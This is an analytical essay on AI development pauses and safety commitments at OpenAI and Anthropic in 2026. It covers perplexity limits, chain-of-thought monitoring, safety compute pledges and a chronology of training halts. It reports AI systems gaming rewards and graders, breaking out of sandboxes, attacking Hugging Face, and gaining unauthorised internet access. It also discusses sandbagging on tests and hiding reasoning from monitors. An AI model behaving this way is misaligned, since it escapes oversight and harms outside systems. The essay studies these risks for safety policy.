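Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a ceiling on perplexity. He took 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on a capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity ceiling would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, and companies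 that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

### Comparing companies

Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so their published scores aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 90 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although it predicts no better than the first.

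Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that an adjustment would be easy, and Ivanov made one in his own study. A shared test text is harder to arrange. OpenAI's sample comes from its private code, and if the company gave it to rivals, it could no longer be sure that their models hadn't trained on it. An outside tester could keep a private sample, but would need access to the probabilities that each company's pretrained models assign to it.

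### Would more tests help?

Pachocki's original proposal already based the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than Kaplan's objections suggest. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for the share of research that AI does, the oversight of AI agents, and the company's use of computing power.

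A rule could set several limits and forbid a model from passing *any* of them. If one of the limits were on an index of capability, the rule would count gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity might miss. OpenAI's scores on the index of the research group Epoch AI rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while the perplexity of its models barely changed. Companies would also have less reason to switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning if gains from both counted towards a limit.

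The measures would also complement each other because they become available at different times. A company can track loss during pretraining and stop the run when the loss reaches the limit. It learns the finished model's index score only after post-training, when the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

Using more tests does less to prevent cheating. A company would have to make its model look weak on every measure, which Kaplan expects to cost more than distorting loss alone. But a model can also underperform on capability tests without its developer causing it to. If companies may weigh the measures against one another instead of treating each as a limit, they regain much of the discretion that a shared number was supposed to remove.

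### Monitoring as the condition for going further

OpenAI's researchers define monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) recommended more investment in this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

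Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail if a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, or if it can control what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. These indicators are imperfect, but together they led the researchers to expect more capable models to be harder to monitor this way.

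As perplexity falls, a model can do more reasoning that no monitor reads, so a limit on perplexity is partly a limit on hidden reasoning. This is a better argument for OpenAI's measure than the general claim about intelligence. The same link makes Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning more serious, because a company that reached the limit and turned to reinforcement learning might produce models with more control over what their monitors read.

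Developers could instead limit hidden reasoning directly by capping the length of task a model can complete without writing anything down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all frontier developers to publish this measure alongside perplexity, as OpenAI has done. It tracks hidden reasoning more directly than perplexity does, but a model could deliberately do badly on it.

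Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone that would allow developers to pass the limit. Developers would have to show that the successor works, but he expects models to become better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a monitor that performs well on planted sabotage could still miss real sabotage.

### A ceiling or a speed limit

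A ceiling on how capable models may become differs from a speed limit, which restricts how fast developers reach a given level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's plan to use waiting periods to prevent full recursive self-improvement a "speed limit".

Suppose the best model is at 0.76. With a ceiling at 0.70, its developer could continue at the 2026 pace for almost five months, but would then have to stop until its safeguards passed, however long that took. With a speed limit of 0.04 a year, the developer would take eighteen months to reach 0.70 and could then continue even if nobody had improved the safeguards.

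A ceiling is the stronger protection if developers know roughly where the danger begins and can recognise adequate safeguards. Developers can't yet do either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a ceiling would become an indefinite halt, or companies would lower the standard of evidence. Someone who thinks developers should never build what they can't control would accept the halt, but a company that agreed to the ceiling as a temporary measure might not.

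Stein-Perlman also objects that research would continue while the limit held models' capabilities in place. If a developer spent a year at 0.70 and its methods improved at the 2026 pace, it would be ready to train a model at about 0.54 as soon as the limit was lifted. That step would be as large as the one from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. OpenAI's plan for successive limits would reduce the jump if the next limit were close to the last, but it wouldn't help if somebody stole the accumulated methods and ignored the agreement. Limiting how fast models' scores may improve would also let unused methods accumulate. Stein-Perlman prefers to slow the research itself, with caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before companies may use new models.

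Developers could also combine a ceiling with a speed limit. In the example, the speed limit would give them eighteen months instead of five to work out what evidence to require before letting a model exceed the ceiling.

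## How the time gained is used for safety research

Slowing down reduces risk only if safety work advances in the meantime. A company that delays a model by three months and then trains it with the same safeguards only postpones the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three factors in developing AI safely: progress on safety, evaluation of risk, and restraint in building more capable models. Capability thresholds belong to evaluation, while halts, waiting periods and ceilings belong to restraint. None of them determines how much safety research a company does with the time it gains.

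Time and effort can partly replace each other. Suppose a company expects to be able to build a certain model in 12 months, but needs 24 months of safety work at its present level of effort before it can build the model safely. It could delay the model by 12 months, double the effort, or delay by four months and raise the effort by half (16 × 1.5 = 24). By this arithmetic, the 37 days that Gould and Bostock attribute to 14-day waits would help a company with a year left about as much as a 10% increase in safety effort. This is only approximate, because some experiments take a fixed time and new staff need months to become useful. Even so, how a company uses its people and computers could easily matter more than a short delay.

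### Using AI to make later AI safe

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do more and more of their safety work. People would first test and constrain an early model well enough to rely on its work. They would then use it for research on aligning and controlling the next model, which would help with the one after that.

Many people who worry about AI dismiss this plan because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. Cotra thinks the principle is sound, since the police use cars and computers just as criminals do. She is more concerned that there might be only 12 months between the automation of AI research and AI that nobody can control.

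The plan depends on a period in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. People must be able to see that period coming, and it must last at least about six months without a drastic slowdown. If AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks of reaching some level of generality, nobody would have time to respond.

Using AI for safety research also depends on the order in which AI's abilities develop. Models might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, then discover a training method that quickly produces a general superintelligence. People would know that crunch time had begun but would have no AI able to help with safety. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research resembles the machine-learning work AI already does well, and AI greatly speeds up the work of her friends who do such research. She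 expects AI to help less with negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy.

During crunch time, companies would by default put almost all of their AI labour into improving AI. A full pause would cut that share to zero, and Cotra wants people to consider the options in between. She would redirect the labour to alignment, finding and fixing flaws in critical systems before attackers exploit them, defences against new pathogens, and tools that help people reason and compromise. If the models were poor at one of these tasks, companies could use the models' skill at AI research to improve their performance on it.

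If the world were about to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI in one year, Cotra would want to stretch that to ten years or longer. She would rather developers advance slowly throughout than stop for a decade and then jump ahead. A slow advance would give safety researchers steadily better models to work with, although each improvement would also make those models harder to control.

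### How the plan could fail

Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because the companies never redirected much labour. A company might have AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more than its whole human safety staff, but it would be 0.1% of the AI labour. Raising the share to 10% would multiply the AI effort on safety by a hundred, which no realistic delay could match. But the company would be under pressure to stay ahead of its rivals, and Cotra found no figures in the companies' plans for how much labour they would move.

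A company that had never put much AI labour into safety could also spend most of the available time debating whether to start, because large organisations find it hard to change abruptly. Cotra therefore wants companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour they put into safety as models improve, so that no sudden jump is necessary.

The models doing safety research might be misaligned and do poor work on purpose. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that this was mainly a problem for alignment research. Cotra disagreed, because a power-seeking model would also have reason to weaken defences against biological weapons, or tools that might help people notice its actions. People would have to check the work in every field. Checking everything would delay the research, but checking very little might give untrustworthy models the chance to take over.

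Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Flawed tasks got through because there was too little careful human attention, even without any model trying to sabotage the reviews.

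Outside researchers could do some of the work that companies neglect. Cotra suggested that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, prepare to spend heavily on AI labour for safety, much as it now pays researchers' salaries. But a company might refuse to sell its best models during crunch time, or charge too much because it could use the same processors to improve its own AI. And if a developer holds back a model for safety reasons without making an exception for outside safety researchers, they have to work with older models than the company's own staff use.

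### When safety costs most

Researchers sometimes call the extra resources needed to build a system safely a "safety tax". One argument is that, for risks to humanity's survival, this tax is highest when AI is mildly to moderately more capable than people.

Early systems, about as capable as people, would find it hard to gain independent power or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. One that tried to steer a company from within would have to stay hidden from staff looking for it. Much later, researchers should understand well how to build systems that reason safely and need little supervision. In between, systems would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while the methods for controlling them were still new.

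In that middle period, AI may also have sped up capability research much more than safety research. Suppose a company wants one unit of safety research for every ten of capability research, and a unit of each costs the same. It would spend about 9% of its research budget on safety. If AI made capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, the company would have to spend 33% to keep the same ratio. If the two speed-ups were reversed, it would need to spend only 2%. A flat pledge of 20% could therefore be more than enough or too little, depending on which kind of research AI sped up more.

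A developer can reduce the extra resources that safety will require by making AI better at safety research before capability research gets too far ahead. It also makes sense to negotiate agreements early, because companies will find it harder to commit those resources once more are needed.

This argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and both ends of the curve are open to doubt. The low tax at the far end depends on AI becoming good at questions nobody can settle by experiment, including philosophical ones. At the near end, the attack on Hugging Face shows that systems can cause harm well before they threaten humanity's survival. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would not be an existential catastrophe,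 so it doesn't refute the argument, but a company that saved its safety effort for the peak would be poorly prepared for it.

### What Amodei would do with more time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use the technology.

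In a recent experiment that would not have been possible with a 2023 model, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to carry out long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

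The argument is weaker for work that doesn't require capable models. Companies could have used a pause in 2023 to secure their computers, and governments could have used it to write laws and train inspectors. Cotra also recommends starting early on physical projects with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Some of the time that Amodei now wants would go to security work that Anthropic could have begun years ago.

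More time also helps less if nobody knows how to use it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). A company can't say in advance how many months it will take to find a plan, the way it can schedule the repair of a known security flaw.

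Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. If he is right, a company could spend all the time it gained on better monitoring and security and still lack a way to align the models that follow.

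### Anthropic's dated goals

The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap cover some of this work, and Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to cooperate. The May 2026 edition recorded this progress:

| Goal | Target date | Status on 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | Spring 2026 | Completed, with two projects under way |
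| Report on how changes in data retention could improve safeguards | Spring 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no follow-up goal set |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Not yet due |
| Finish the next stages of the security research projects | 15 and 30 September 2026 | One stage postponed from 15 May |
| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution, which describes how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Not yet due |
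| Test safeguards internally better than hundreds of outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Automate the investigation of attacks that misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Keep central records of critical AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; given extra resources |

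The two goals Anthropic had completed by May were preparatory ones, starting some projects and writing a report. It postponed a stage of the research projects by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broader list of security improvements, which it judged more valuable, perhaps rightly. Anthropic decided against a new target for data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

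Anthropic has left itself little room for further delays. Three of its goals are due on 1 January 2027, just before automated research could, in its view, plausibly arrive. A delay like the one it announced in May 2026 would move them to mid-May 2027, when research might already be automated. The broader security improvements aren't due until July 2027, and Anthropic doesn't include them among the goals it expects to meet by the time research is automated.

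The one alignment goal doesn't require Anthropic to find a new method for aligning more capable models. The public version, from which Anthropic has removed some sensitive details, also sets no minimum for the staff, money or computing power for safety. Anthropic could meet every goal on time without directing any particular share of its AI labour to safety research.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

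In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which makes the project an early version of the plan that Cotra describes.

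Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI hadn't published a delivery schedule or named anyone to check it, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people familiar with the team disclosed it.

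Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the 20% would soon have become a much smaller share. The words "to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, while the company's total kept growing. If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

*share = starting share ÷ gᵗ*

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, a total that triples every year, and promises its safety team 20% of what it has now over the next four years. The promise could mean that the team gets 20 units every year, or that it gets 5 units a year, for a total of 20.

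| Time since the promise | Company's total | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Three years | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, the team would receive 2% of the company's computing power on the generous reading and 0.5% on the other.

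The safety team's share of the company's compute is a better guide than the absolute amount to whether safety research is keeping up. Better algorithms would let the team do more each year with a fixed amount of compute, but they also help the rest of the company, and each generation of models may bring new safety problems. The absolute amount would matter most if the team had to solve one problem of a fixed size.

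Promising a share of *current* computing power would solve the problem of growth, but the company would still have to specify which total the share is taken from. If it used 60% of its processors to serve customers and 40% for research, 20% of its research computing would be 8% of the whole. The safety team would also have to find good uses for three times as much computing power each year as the year before, which would be difficult without more staff or AI researchers.

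### Moving staff from capabilities to safety

Anthropic's most recent pledge of resources came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic had already moved dozens of others in recent months for an indefinite period, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models).

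Earlier in the year, the company had made a larger but temporary move, redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Moving capability researchers to safety work adds to that work and also slows the loop in which AI improves AI, whereas moving product engineers delays new features but does little to slow that loop. If a company had 1,000 people working on capabilities and 200 on safety, moving 100 of the capability researchers would change the ratio from 5:1 to 3:1. Hiring 100 new safety researchers instead would change it only to 3.3:1, and capability research would continue at full speed.

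The people who train models know where problems are likely to arise, which makes them valuable to an alignment or security team. But a pretraining specialist who moves in December won't be an experienced alignment researcher by January, when Anthropic may begin its postponed training run, so the transfer will help most if it continues after the delay. According to Parekh, Amodei considers the transfer an experiment, like the 14-day wait, so the company could reverse it.

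Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic hasn't paused smaller-scale capability research. Amodei expects this research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay to the next model.

Staff numbers will become less informative as AI does more of the work. At a company with 1,000 researchers and OpenAI's ratio of three days of agent work to each day of human work, moving 100 people to safety research would shift 10% of the human labour. If their agents continued to work on capability research, the move would shift only 2.5% of the total labour.

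### Choosing a unit that outsiders can check

A company could instead promise computing power or AI working hours for safety research. Every unit has a weakness that would let the company overstate its safety work.

| Unit | What an outsider could check | How a company could inflate the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Payroll and team lists | Rename teams, or count work that mainly serves customers |
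| Computing power | Records of what each cluster ran | Count the filters that screen customers' requests |
| AI working hours | Records of the tasks assigned to agents | Give agents large amounts of easy, low-value work |

Staff are the easiest to count, but their job titles can mislead. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Counting all 150 as safety staff would overstate the effort, because reliability work keeps a service running for customers.

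Computing power is harder to hide because use of large clusters is logged in detail. But filtering customers' requests can count as safety work, and it uses more computing power as sales grow, so a company could report a rising share for safety while giving its alignment researchers nothing extra. A useful pledge would count computing power for safety research separately from computing power for running safeguards.

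AI working hours come closest to what Cotra wants companies to redirect, but they are also the easiest to inflate. An agent can write thousands of trivial tests overnight, and an hour of work by a company's best model is worth more than an hour by last year's model. An evaluator would need to know which models did the work and to read a sample of it. Even then, evaluators would sometimes disagree about what to count, because experienced researchers often disagree about which safety experiments are worth running.

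These difficulties also make it hard to write such a pledge into law. Cotra points out that if a law required companies to use half of their computing power for safety, inspectors would have to ask every team leader what the team was doing and know enough to judge the answer. She doubts that regulators have enough people who could do this. If the companies agreed among themselves to use half for safety, they would probably face antitrust problems.

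As a first step, Cotra wants companies to report what shares of their human labour, internal AI use and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) go to safety and to capabilities. Inflating all three figures would be harder than inflating one, and a series of reports would show whether safety's share was rising as models improved. The companies' own descriptions are much vaguer. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks, a phrase that could mean 10% or 40%.

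A company could also promise a result and decide for itself how much to spend. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei would rather see new models blocked until matching safeguards are ready than see a cap on the computing power used for AI research, because blocking models gives companies a reason to build safer technology. If a company can't train its next model until a safeguard works, it has a commercial reason to put its best people on that safeguard, and it gains nothing by relabelling other work as safety. But it would gain from setting an easy test, so somebody else would have to set the test.

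## Training pauses, containment and release limits in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for safety reasons more than once. OpenAI halted training twice. Anthropic paused parts of its training and testing, cut its models off from the internet and withheld new models from customers. These actions are the best available evidence of how the two companies might behave during a period of rapid capability gain, although none was a response to AI speeding up AI research.

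### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Redwood Research, another outside group that OpenAI brought in, also concluded that the agents were seeking a better score and had no longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

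OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Nolan dates the pause to August, but an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates it to July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes OpenAI's pause as one in reinforcement learning, so pretraining could presumably continue.

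OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level may have required this pause, since the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at that level for cybersecurity. But Nolan and Axios connect the pause to the attack, not the framework. A fixed two-week pause would also be an odd way to keep a promise to halt until adequate safeguards exist.

### OpenAI's September halt

The second halt was broader. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. From 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use on its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists internal use among the activities that later resumed, so OpenAI's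 researchers had apparently also lost at least some use of their best models. This halt therefore came closer than the year's other stops to interrupting the loop in which AI improves AI.

OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. According to SnipVote, the halt had begun five days earlier. OpenAI later attributed it to the research model's internet access, although news reports had linked it to the disclosure.

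OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The evidence behind that decision appeared on 23 October in a Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access, then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported it.

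An attempted breakout is much better evidence of an environment's security than a manager's confidence. But a test that finds new flaws shows that the environment was weaker than the company had believed, and reveals little about how many flaws remain. Repeating the attack after each round of repairs, and resuming only after several attacks had found nothing, would be more convincing.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report.

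OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. This is a forecast rather than a commitment, because OpenAI did not name any event that would oblige it to stop.

### Anthropic's pauses in training and testing

In February, before any of the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. The model had shown signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic says it had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks before continuing.

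In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month because its vetting of them was falling behind. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Every repaired environment also had to pass a new review before entering another training run. The freeze was narrower than a halt to training, but it had a clear condition for ending and was prompted by a known weakness rather than an attack.

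The summer pauses came later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In all these cases the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards.

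Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. By 31 August both kinds of testing and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them or a better version of the monitor was ready. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

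Stopping tests removes the risk that a model will cause damage during a test, but the company also learns less about what its unreleased models can do. If training continues while tests are stopped, a model could become more dangerous without anyone measuring the change. Anthropic reduced this problem by also pausing some of the riskier training, though most of its model development apparently continued.

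A developer can stop in response to an incident only if someone notices it. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If staff had noticed the January incident when it happened, they could have begun closing the gaps in outside testing six months before the July disclosures.

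### Cutting models off from the internet

Containment means limiting what a model can reach and who can use it. Unlike a pause, it can stay in place while research continues. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and made internal services verify one another's identity.

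These restrictions did not prevent the incidents disclosed in July, which occurred in an outside tester's environment where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic concedes that its spring effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the models from the internet by default and to check the isolation before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

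Another new practice is for testers to instruct a model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had taken a similar step a few weeks earlier, when it barred internet access from its frontier training.

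Tests without the live internet are less informative about how an agent will behave once customers give it a browser. But a company that blocks access by default doesn't have to decide each time whether a particular model is trustworthy enough, which is a considerable advantage under time pressure.

### Holding models back from customers

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. In April it presented Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, to use in securing software. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month and found that the ability to exploit software flaws had clearly jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less certain that the ability to find flaws had improved.

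Amodei later listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he wrote that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had held a clear lead over that one competitor in this skill for eight months, and had kept Mythos-class models off the general market for about half of that time.

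A stop can also come from outside the company. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to some of its models on national security grounds. Wallis (2026), in *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*, criticised the order as missing too many critical points. The order shows that a government can halt the use of a model quickly, but not whether it would choose the right model or the right moment.

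On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no fixed length and is to last until the classifiers improve. It is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, though some news reports conflated the two.

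Amodei, quoted by Johnson, also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. During crunch time, this could matter more than either limit on public release, because only internal limits prevent a developer from using a model for research on its successor. How much the delay slowed Anthropic's research depends on how long the limits lasted and which staff they covered.

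### The stops compared

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What could continue | Length | Condition for resuming | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: limited Mythos release | A leap in hacking ability | General release | Use by selected cyber defenders | About four months from February | Stronger cyber safeguards | None cited |
| Anthropic: April freeze | Vetting fell behind | Changes to training environments | Other training | About a month | Repair and a new review | None cited |
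| OpenAI: first pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | Other training | Two weeks | A fixed period, as reported | Possibly the halt at the Critical level |
| Anthropic: summer pauses | Incidents during outside tests | Cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitoring or manual review | None cited |
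| OpenAI: September halt | A model gained internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use on its most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | None cited |
| Anthropic: internet suspension | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Evaluations without it | Open-ended, from October | None reported | None cited |
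| Anthropic: release pause | Misuse classifiers below standard | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models, internal work | Still in force on 30 November | Better classifiers | Its policy expects strong safeguards but doesn't guarantee them |

### How much the stops cost

OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, or about 27% of the July–September quarter if both fell within it, as the reports suggest. The company lost less training time than that, because the first pause covered only some training. Even so, it gave up a noticeable amount of time in a close race, which many people would not have expected a year earlier.

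The financial cost of Anthropic's November measures is harder to judge. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delays would cost little, or that a company able to delay must be well ahead. They may also have been reacting to something else, such as that weekend's rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Whatever the reason, the rise does not support the idea that a company's shares will always fall if it slows down. A six-month halt while a rival was catching up would be a much harder test of investors' support.

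Amodei's list of nine costly decisions is also limited as evidence because he chose the examples himself while answering a critic. There is no matching list of occasions when Anthropic considered a stop and carried on. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. A rule with a written trigger would help because people could count how often the trigger occurred and how often the company acted.

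### Judgement at the time or rules in advance

One could conclude from 2026 that companies don't need written promises to pause. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can define the grounds for a unilateral pause in advance, and he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. The year's events partly support his doubt. OpenAI paused after several hundred agents attacked a model-sharing platform, a trigger that a 2023 policy was unlikely to name. Judgement also let Anthropic close only its riskiest training environments, where a crude rule might have closed all of them or none.

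The pressure Karnofsky described against declaring that a threshold had been crossed also mattered less after the Hugging Face attack, because the damage had already made the crossing clear without anyone having to declare it.

But this is also why the record is less reassuring for automated AI research. Research that speeds up by a few per cent each month may never produce an event as definite as a break-in, and a company that waits for an incident could wait until it can no longer correct its models. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer's pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

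On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures. In early April, its security team determined that the company's exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". The promise referred to specific standards, so it might not have applied even if it had still been in force, but the situation was close to the one it had been written for. Anthropic responded by moving staff and freezing its training environments while training more capable models.

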